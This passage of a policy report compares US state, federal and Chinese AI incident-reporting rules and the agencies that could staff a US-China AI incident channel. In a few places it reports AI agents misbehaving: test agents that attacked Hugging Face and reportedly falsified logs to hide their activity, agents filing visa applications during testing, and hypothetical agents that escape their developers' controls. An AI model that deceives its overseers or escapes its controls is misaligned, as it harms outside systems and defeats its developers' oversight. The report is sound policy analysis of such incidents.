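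The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not appear to require companies to report incidents to the government. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable. An auditor might find an incident months later, but the reported terms do not require anyone to tell federal officials.

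### China's deadlines in hours

Chinese companies have much shorter time limits for reporting incidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued its *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures* in September 2025, and they took effect that November. They cover anyone who runs a network in China or provides services there through one. An incident can result from an attack, human action or faulty software, so a runaway agent could cause one without an attacker.

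China's measures divide incidents into four levels and require reports on all but the lowest. An incident must be reported if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The loss or theft of important data must also be reported if it poses a fairly serious threat to national security. California's threshold for property damage from a catastrophic risk is more than a thousand times higher than China's threshold for direct losses.

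In China, an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report an incident to the police and the authority that protects its sector. If the incident is in one of the top two severity levels, that authority has half an hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security. Most other companies have four hours to report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which has one more hour to report a top-level incident to Beijing. If everyone meets these limits, national officials know about a major incident within five hours.

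The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the penalties for operators that neglect their security or reporting duties. These range from a warning or a small fine to a maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are exceptionally grave. A new article, the law's first on AI, commits the state to supporting AI research, monitoring risks and strengthening supervision, but gives companies no new duty to report AI incidents. It is unclear whether any lower-level Chinese rule issued in 2026 goes further.

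Two other Chinese rules come closer to requiring developers to report incidents. Since 2025, companies that process data over networks have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours if a defect in one of their products or services endangers national security or the public interest. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in its agent would probably have to report it under this rule, even if its own network was unharmed. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content and illegal use of their services, but set no deadline in hours.

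### The duties compared

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developer of the frontier model | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer of the frontier model | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
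| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Developer of the frontier model | Emergency management agency and attorney general, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| CIRCIA, under White House review on 11 November | Organisation that suffers the incident | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Subpoena, then court action |
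| Federal model reviews and the White House Accord | No known duty | No one | None | None |
| China's incident measures: critical infrastructure | Network operator | Police and the sector's protection authority | 1 hour | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
| China's incident measures: most other networks | Network operator | Provincial internet regulator | 4 hours | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
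| China's rule on dangerous product defects | Company that provides the product or service | The competent authority | 24 hours | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
| China's generative AI rules | Provider of a public service | The competent authority | No limit in hours | Penalties under related laws |

### From the state capital to Washington

An incident report filed with California does not automatically reach the federal government. The state's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services "may" forward it, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. Illinois has the same arrangement. New York's office may send reports to other government bodies at its discretion. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests, so federal officials could not count on learning about an incident from the press.

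The states will publish summaries, but these can't serve as warnings. California's annual report starts in 2027 and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029.

The federal government can also learn of an incident from a developer's employees. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing incident risks if they report a serious danger to the public directly to a federal authority. The protection does not require anyone to report.

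The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the most likely to produce a quick federal warning, because the developer could choose the FBI as the suitable authority. But it could also choose a local police force, which might not know that a channel to Beijing exists.

### Incidents inside the laboratory

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally. Every three months by default, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. But the high thresholds for harm still apply, and they would exclude many of the incidents that might alarm another country.

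It is unclear whether California law requires OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. There is no public sign that the attack killed or injured anyone, so any duty to report it would probably rest on the clause about deception. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents meant to deceive OpenAI or Hugging Face, and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

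China's generative AI rules do not apply to models that a company has not offered to the public. China's incident-reporting measures have no such exception, but they concern harm to networks and data. A Chinese laboratory that lost control of an agent for an hour but found its own systems intact might conclude that it had nothing to report.

### When the developer does not know

The time limit for a state report starts only when the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has happened. OpenAI did not connect the July attack with its own test until a week after the agents had finished. If the incident had qualified and all three laws had been in force, the 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August.

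A victim's report can start the process earlier than the developer's. If Hugging Face had been a large Chinese company, it would have had to notify its provincial regulator within four hours, days before OpenAI had anything to report.

CISA could find an agent's developer faster if it received reports from both sides of an incident. Its new form, introduced on 9 November, uses a standard vocabulary for attack methods, which MeriTalk says will help the agency connect incidents that seem unrelated. But for now, a developer's report goes to a state office, and CISA may never see it.

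A company may also know what happened but have good reason not to report it. If Anthropic's allegations are right, Moonshot sent footage from outside Chinese military facilities to an American company's servers. This could count as a reportable loss of important data, which would have given Moonshot four hours to report its own conduct. The regulator seems to have learned of this from Anthropic's report instead, since its inquiry became public only afterwards.

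### Open-weight models

Open-weight models leave the largest gap, because the person running the model may have no duty to report an incident, and the company that does may not know about it. Suppose someone in Ohio downloads a Chinese model, builds an agent with it and loses control of the agent. The state laws place their duties on whoever trained the model, so this person has no duty to report under them. The Chinese developer cannot see what the agent does and has no logs to send to anyone.

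New York's law covers frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it could apply to a Chinese developer whose model someone runs in Manhattan. But a report within 72 hours seems unlikely, because the model would have to exceed the 10²⁶ threshold, the developer would have to learn of the incident, and New York would have to enforce a penalty against a company in China.

The victim might report the attack to CISA in the United States or to its provincial regulator in China. It could describe the intrusion and the address it came from, but often could not identify the model. The person running the agent may keep logs, but can also delete them or never turn logging on. Neither government could then say with confidence whose model was involved.

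Bessent, quoted by Brown, estimates that some Chinese open models are 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones. He says they can go anywhere in the world and lack guardrails. But open-weight models from American companies have the same reporting gap.

### Triolo's condition

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Neither country fully meets the first condition. The three American laws written for AI companies require reports to the states, and two of them have yet to take effect. China has a national system with short reporting deadlines, but built it for network security, so it covers an AI incident only if the harm or the defect fits those rules.

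The state laws' thresholds could also exclude incidents that the two governments would want to warn each other about. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country, which could easily fail to meet California's definition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The state laws would cover that attack if it harmed patients. A channel built around Triolo's trigger would therefore need a new US rule, while one built around Chan's could use the existing laws for at least some incidents.

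Domestic laws arguably need not come first, because Washington could pass on what companies volunteer from the day the channel opens. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of incidents that no known law obliged them to publish, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities. But Washington would depend on each company's willingness to report its own incidents, and Beijing could not tell whether a month without reports meant that no incidents had occurred.

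The state laws would make a federal reporting duty fairly easy to add. All three let a developer meet its state reporting obligations by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, once the state has approved that rule. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

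## What security, foreign and defence agencies can see and do

Neither country has a single agency that watches for AI incidents abroad, controls the companies involved and speaks to the other government. American intelligence agencies see a great deal of foreign network traffic, but they mostly have to ask American developers for help. China's security agencies can demand a company's records, but the foreign ministry usually talks to Washington. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiated the channel, run economic policy and do not supervise the agencies that would investigate an incident.

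### Intelligence services, police and internet regulators

The NSA, part of the defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's classified networks. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and began probing servers in other countries, the NSA might notice before any American company did. US law lets the NSA target foreigners abroad fairly freely but requires an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to target an American, so the agency can watch a laboratory in Beijing more easily than one in San Francisco.

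The NSA learns about American models mainly from their developers. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, has the agency's director use a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. A bill introduced in the House on 10 November would make the access compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

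The FBI can use subpoenas and search warrants to force an American company to hand over evidence, though the company can contest them in court. The June order makes it a priority for prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI agents to break into computers. But the main US computer-crime law punishes people who gain access intentionally, so if an agent left its test environment without anyone meaning it to, the FBI could investigate but prosecutors might have no one to charge.

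CISA defends the civilian federal government's networks and collects reports from victims of cyberattacks. It can give binding orders to federal agencies but not to AI developers. By June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts like these undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. House Republicans have proposed a board within CISA to investigate the causes of major AI-linked attacks, but it would have no enforcement powers (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*).

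The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, instructs the director to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The director can see what the agencies collect but can't order a company to do anything.

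China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) combines jobs that the United States divides between the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. It spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and guards the Communist Party against political threats. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, lets state security officers inspect electronic equipment and demand data. The officers need only their superiors' approval, not a court's, so a Chinese AI company has no realistic way to refuse.

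The Ministry of Public Security, China's national police force, can inspect a company's network security, seize equipment and detain suspects. The Cyberspace Administration can suspend an online service or demand changes to it, and reportedly sent officials to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's offices in September. In 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, and a year later fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Its officials also staff the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, which gives them more influence over ministries than an ordinary regulator has. No American regulator has a similar general power over AI services.

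These agencies can meet if their leaders allow it. The FBI has an office in the US embassy in Beijing and works with the Ministry of Public Security on drug cases. In May 2023, then-CIA director William Burns met Chinese intelligence officials in Beijing. But the services also work against each other. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) publicly accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, and American prosecutors have repeatedly charged hackers who allegedly worked for the MSS.

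The two sides also differ over what counts as a threat. In September, China's spy chief warned that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government, as Brown reported. The MSS might therefore treat an American chatbot spreading banned political material as a security incident, while the NSA probably would not.

### Foreign ministries

The State Department and China's foreign ministry are the most closely matched agencies in the two countries. Each talks to the other country every day through embassies, and neither can order a company to do anything. Both depend on other agencies for technical facts. A diplomat can deliver a warning about a runaway agent, but can't tell from embassy reports whether the developer has switched it off.

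The State Department has only a small formal role in American AI security. NSPM-11 gives it only one task, to develop a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI, and the June executive order gives it none. But it does have a legal claim to be involved in the channel, because the Case-Zablocki Act requires any American agency to consult the Secretary of State before concluding an international agreement. Bessent would therefore have to consult the State Department before turning his notification rules into a binding agreement.

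The two top diplomats also have more influence than their departments. Rubio was both Secretary of State and Trump's acting national security adviser when Horizon published its guide in June. Wang Yi heads the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which ranks above the foreign ministry.

### Armed forces

The Secretary of War is in the chain of command between the president and American forces, but China's defence minister commands no troops, and the defence ministry mostly handles foreign contacts and administration. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls the PLA, the armed wing of the Communist Party rather than of the state.

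This has caused disputes about who should talk to whom. In 2021, US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin sought talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the commission, but Beijing considered the defence minister Austin's proper counterpart. If a US defence secretary called the minister about a drone behaving strangely, the minister couldn't order Chinese forces to hold back.

US and Chinese field commanders are sometimes better matched. The Korea Times reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin in Canada in September 2026. Yang heads the Chinese command responsible for the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea, where an encounter between autonomous vehicles would be especially dangerous.

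American law limits what such meetings can cover. In 1999 Congress barred the Pentagon from any exchange with the PLA that would create a national security risk by exposing sensitive subjects, including surveillance operations and advanced military capabilities. An American officer might be allowed to tell the PLA that a drone had malfunctioned but not to show the sensor recordings that would support the claim.

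The Department of War influences companies mainly through contracts. Under NSPM-11, it must make sure that no company can disable or substantially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law permits, it must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly breach the policy. In an incident involving a military system, the developer might therefore need the department's approval to shut down its own model.

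NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", but only as dealing with an AI system's loss of performance or data. An agent that worked as designed but harmed a Chinese hospital could fall outside this definition. The memorandum's classified annex may contain a broader definition.

### Technical testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Horizon notes that CAISI has voluntary agreements with the leading American developers and has also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. The June order gives CAISI no task by name and provides for consulting its parent agency only on the classified test and the voluntary framework. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian body such as CAISI, rather than the NSA, should do the government's evaluations.

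China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes formed in 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also tests models. Neither can compel a developer to cooperate, but the Cyberspace Administration can, because companies must assess their generative AI services and register them with it before offering them to the public. Banned political content has been a major focus of these assessments, and CAISI has no reason to test for it in the same way.

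Bessent has not said which institutions would handle the exchange on testing that he expects. Since 2011, annual spending laws have barred Kratsios's White House science office from working bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises the work or the office certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it is safe. The restriction does not name CAISI, so CAISI is freer to meet Chinese testers.

Another part of the Commerce Department has shown that the US government can compel a developer to act. In June 2026, according to Horizon, it used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. Officials could perhaps use the same power to cut off foreign users during an incident, but it would not reach a model that its developer was testing only inside the United States.

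### Bessent and He

Treasury had little to do with AI policy until early 2026. Horizon traces Treasury's new role to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, which led Bessent to call in the heads of the largest banks. The June order put Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*). Treasury can also freeze the assets of foreign hackers, but it can't search an AI company's servers.

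He Lifeng oversees finance and trade. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, has been responsible for science and technology, and neither man controls the MSS or the PLA. Bessent and He can each take an urgent matter to their country's leader, and in a crisis that access may matter more than their formal powers. But they would first have to learn of the matter from an agency that doesn't answer to them.

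### Powers and limits compared

| Body | What it can observe | What it can make a company do | Main limit | Contact with the other country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NSA | Foreign networks, and models that developers volunteer | Little on its own authority | Needs a court order to target Americans | None publicly known |
| US: FBI | Evidence from companies and victims | Hand over records | Companies can go to court | Embassy office, cooperation on drug cases |
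| US: CISA | Civilian federal networks, victims' reports | Little until the CIRCIA rule takes effect | Binding directives cover only federal agencies | None publicly known |
| US: Director of National Intelligence | What the intelligence agencies collect | Nothing | No police or regulatory powers | At the president's discretion |
| China: Ministry of State Security | Foreign networks, Chinese companies' data | Hand over data, allow inspections | Approval from superiors, not a court | Rare and usually secret |
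| China: Ministry of Public Security | Chinese networks, police evidence | Hand over records, repair security faults | Approval from superiors, not a court | Cooperation with the FBI on drug cases |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Incident reports, registered AI services | Suspend or change a service | Party direction | Joined the 2024 talks in Geneva |
| Both foreign ministries | Diplomatic reports | Nothing | Depend on other agencies for technical facts | Daily |
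| US: Department of War | Its own sensors and systems | Accept contract terms or lose the contract | 1999 law on exchanges with the PLA | Working groups, commanders' meetings |
| China: Central Military Commission | Its own sensors and systems | Meet its terms for military suppliers | Party control | Mostly through the defence ministry |
| US: Commerce Department | Models that developers give CAISI | Restrict exports, including foreign access to a model | CAISI's tests are voluntary | No announced role |
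| China: testing institutes | Models that developers submit | Nothing on their own authority | Depend on regulators for access | Academic meetings |
| US: Treasury | Financial records, flaws shared through Gold Eagle | Stop dealing with parties under sanctions | No power to search AI developers | Bessent's talks with He |
| China: He Lifeng | What economic ministries report to him | Nothing directly | No authority over security services | His talks with Bessent |

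### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump named Clayton on 4 October to head a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

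The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported that the group's charter calls for dealing with AI threats without overregulating the industry (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) adds that the Force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and how they could respond with their existing powers. Townhall is a conservative outlet and gives no source for this, but Clayton has since confirmed much of it.

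On 17 October he said that a central priority was deciding how AI companies report incidents and how government and industry respond. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).

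Clayton illustrated the need for reporting with a case that affected the US government itself. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government had "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and prevent a repeat. He mentioned no legal power behind this instruction. A company that wants good relations with Washington will probably comply anyway, but officials can't count on that from every developer.

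The Force has no publicly announced role in the channel with China, and neither Bessent nor Rubio is among the Force's leaders. Clayton could end up deciding how incidents are reported to the US government while Bessent negotiates what the US tells China about them.

Congress may give the powers to another body. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a system shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, but one of its sponsors has since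 proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal rules.

### What an agency gains by keeping quiet

Clayton's two jobs could conflict. As head of the Force, he wants the government to hear about incidents quickly, while some of the intelligence agencies he oversees may not want China to learn what they know.

Suppose the NSA is reading a Chinese laboratory's internal messages and learns that one of the laboratory's AI agents has escaped onto hospital servers in Guangzhou. A warning could help engineers stop the agent before patients are harmed. But Chinese officials would wonder how the US knew, search the laboratory's network and probably cut off the NSA's access. If the NSA kept quiet, it could keep reading the messages and find out how the agent had defeated its developer's controls. China's Ministry of State Security would face the same choice if it learned of an American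 AI agent's escape while spying on the developer.

An incident can also produce intelligence without any spying. For example, Moonshot allegedly relayed Chengdu surveillance footage to Anthropic. Warning Beijing about such a leak would encourage it to stop the leak. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

American officials have warned rivals before, telling both Iran and Russia in 2024 about planned terrorist attacks on their territory. A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, of impending threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. But the directive covers only intentional violence, so it would probably not apply to a runaway AI agent that nobody intended to cause harm. It also lets an agency withhold a warning to protect its sources.

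### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a formal method for making a similar choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an American agency finds an unknown flaw in software, the government uses this process to decide whether to tell the maker, so that the flaw can be repaired, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. An "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The government began using the process around 2010, and the White House published the current rules in November 2017 as *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*.

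The process has six steps:

1. Submission. An agency that finds a new flaw, unknown to the public, describes it to a secretariat that the NSA runs. It also recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. Notification. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and say whether they agree.
3. Discussion. If an agency disagrees, specialists from both sides have seven business days to reach a consensus or set out options.
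4. Decision. The Equities Review Board, with members from ten departments and agencies, tries to agree and otherwise takes a majority vote. It weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, its intelligence value, and the effects on American companies and foreign relations.
5. Appeal. An agency that loses can take the case to the National Security Council and ultimately to the president.
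6. Follow-up. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board reconsiders every year.

The best-known objection to keeping software flaws secret is that they don't always stay secret. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw in early 2017. By then someone had stolen the tool. That May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, replied in an essay that year that disclosing every flaw would sacrifice important intelligence. He also noted that Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry and that many victims had not installed it.

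How much risk the government takes by keeping a flaw secret depends on how often others find the same one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 6 per cent of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) used public data on widely used software and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. Secrecy looks fairly safe at the lower rate, but the higher one suggests that rivals would steadily find flaws held in a large secret stock.

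Critics also object to the process's secrecy and exceptions. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone in the San Bernardino case, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The 2017 rules still allow agreements with outside partners to restrict disclosure. The government's defenders point to the published rules and to annual reports that Congress now requires. The first public figures, for the 2023 fiscal year, included the number of flaws the government had disclosed (39, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years) but not the number it had withheld.

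By contrast, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait (2016) argued in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* that the process harms intelligence work because officials can't predict a flaw's future value, and because disclosing a flaw can expose operations that used it. The second risk would apply fully to a warning to Beijing, because the warning would go straight to the government the NSA was spying on.

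The board's membership is the most useful feature of the process for AI incidents. The State, Treasury and Commerce departments have seats alongside the NSA and the CIA, so an agency that prefers silence has to defend it before officials who would deal with the consequences. But the process covers software flaws rather than escaped agents, and it is slow. The notification and discussion steps alone can take 13 business days, and the board normally meets once a month. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had finished within three days. A version for AI incidents would need a duty officer who could convene the board the same day, and a fixed limit, in hours, on how long an agency could stay silent.

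China's published rules give the state early access to information about software flaws. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products within 48 hours to the industry ministry, which shares the reports with the police and the national cyber emergency centre. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that such reports also reach organisations that work with the MSS. China has published no procedure for its diplomats or economic officials to argue for disclosure against the ministry's wishes.

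## Which agency should run the line to the other country

The US State Department runs an emergency line to Moscow. US law enforcement and homeland security agencies, the Pentagon and, this year, the Treasury have run others to Beijing. Neither Washington nor Beijing has named an agency to run the AI channel, so the record of these lines is the best evidence on which agency should.

A useful line has to be fast. Its staff need authority to speak for their government, and they must either understand what went wrong or know whom to call. The line also has to stay open when relations are at their worst, because a misread accident would do the most damage then. Intelligence agencies should not be able to collect secrets through it or hold back warnings to protect their sources.

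### The State Department's line to Moscow

On 15 September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) in each capital. Four years earlier, Soviet early-warning equipment had mistakenly detected five American missile launches, and a colonel, Stanislav Petrov, had decided not to escalate the alert. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres that would manage crises and host talks on nuclear doctrine, but the negotiators settled on two offices that exchange messages (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023).

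The American centre is in the State Department, where diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff it day and night. The Soviet Union put its centre in the Ministry of Defence, and Russia has kept it there. A message between them goes through four steps:

1. Writing. The two governments have agreed in advance on a format for each kind of message, such as notice of a missile launch. Officials fill it in and do not need fresh permission from their superiors each time.
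2. Sending. A watch officer sends the message as encrypted email. A separate chat channel lets the two watch teams coordinate, according to the specialist blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016).
3. Translating. Officers at the American end translate incoming messages into English immediately.
4. Passing on. The centre forwards the translation to the agencies that need it.

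The two teams also contact each other every two hours to test the line, so they would soon notice if it failed or if nobody was on duty at the other end. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reports that the American centre also has two back-up sites and reaches Moscow by both satellite and undersea cable.

The centre can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon and cut its link to the Russian military just as American forces were going on high alert. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the NRRC tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia", according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

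Before launching a research rocket in 1995, Norwegian scientists notified Russia's foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian early-warning crews detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if Norway had sent it through the Russian NRRC. A foreign ministry that receives an AI warning must likewise get it to the people who defend networks and command forces.

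### Cyber incidents on a nuclear line

In June 2013, the American and Russian presidents agreed to use the NRRCs for cyber incidents as well. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes three links with different jobs:

- Technical teams in the two governments exchange data on malicious software that seems to come from the other's territory.
- The NRRCs carry formal inquiries about incidents of national concern.
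- A secure voice line connects the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, in case a cyber incident grows into a crisis.

The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, when the Obama administration warned Russia against hacking election systems. In the part of the message that NBC News obtained, the administration said that the law of armed conflict applied in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it. The White House later confirmed the message, according to a press report that Election Law Blog quotes.

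According to the blog post on the cyber link, officials wanted a written channel because every word mattered, and they probably thought the leaders' hotline was too dramatic. But the NRRC's cyber arrangement was meant for technical questions about actual intrusions. The link delivered the message, but one senior intelligence official complained that the warning was "muddled", with no clear line and no stated consequences, and Russia's reply was non-committal.

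The US and Russia have rarely used their 2013 cyber arrangement. For 2017 to 2022, Gottemoeller and Zhukov report almost 13,000 messages under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and 26 about cybersecurity, including messages to other European security partners. New START required both sides to report routine events such as weapons movements, while the cyber arrangement mostly let them ask questions if they wished. An AI channel with no required messages could be used just as rarely.

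The line to Moscow has stayed open despite very bad relations. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American officials then expected Russian notifications to fall below 10 per cent of their 2019 level, but they told Hammer that day-to-day contact between the centres had continued. The treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Russian officials still say they are committed to giving notice of missile launches and to crisis communication.

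### Could Beijing use a similar centre?

China has some experience with this kind of exchange. It has an agreement with Russia on missile launch notifications, and since the 1990s it has exchanged military data with Russia and three Central Asian states. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as "not at all accustomed to routine communications that are not constantly overseen from above". If a duty officer in Beijing has to ask superiors before answering, the delay would cancel out most of the time that agreed formats save.

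Recent events support their doubts. In 2026 the United States proposed a crisis communication arrangement among the five long-established nuclear powers, including China, but they had not agreed to it by May. The Congressional Research Service notes that in July China tested a submarine-launched missile and reportedly gave the United States little advance notice.

The American centre also has a language gap. In 2020 its watch officers worked in six languages, none of them Chinese, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. A House bill, H.R. 8086, would require a linguist proficient in Mandarin and Russian to be on duty at all times (Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*). The bill concerns arms control, so the centre would still need people who understand AI systems.

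### The 2015 cyber agreement

In Washington on 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced an agreement on hacking. Each promised that his government would not hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also promised timely answers to requests for help with cybercrime, and set up a ministerial dialogue to review how well this worked. Officials could use a new hotline to escalate problems with a request.

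The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the American side, with the FBI and intelligence agencies taking part. Guo Shengkun, who ran China's police ministry, led the Chinese side, which included the MSS and the internet regulator. This design has involved more investigators than any other, and between them these agencies could trace an attack, seize computers and arrest people.

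The dialogue met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. The cases discussed at the first meeting included the theft of about 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office. American officials had suspected the Chinese state, but Chinese state media reported that an investigation had found the theft to be an ordinary crime. The MSS, which may itself have been under suspicion, was one of the agencies that investigated, and the public had no way to check the finding.

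Trump's first administration replaced the dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. In October 2017 both sides said they would keep the hotline, but the new dialogue never met again. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the terms of the 2015 agreement. A month later, American prosecutors charged two hackers they accused of working with the MSS. Beijing denied the allegations. There appears to be no public record of the hotline being used in an emergency.

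The agreement may still have had some effect. The security firm FireEye found that the Chinese groups it tracked were breaking into far fewer networks by mid-2016, though the decline began about a year before the agreement. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over hackers who worked on the side, so it is hard to say how much the agreement contributed.

A police line run by the FBI and the Ministry of Public Security would also have been vulnerable in August 2022. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan that month, Beijing suspended cooperation on criminal legal assistance, cross-border crime and drugs.

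### Lines between the two militaries

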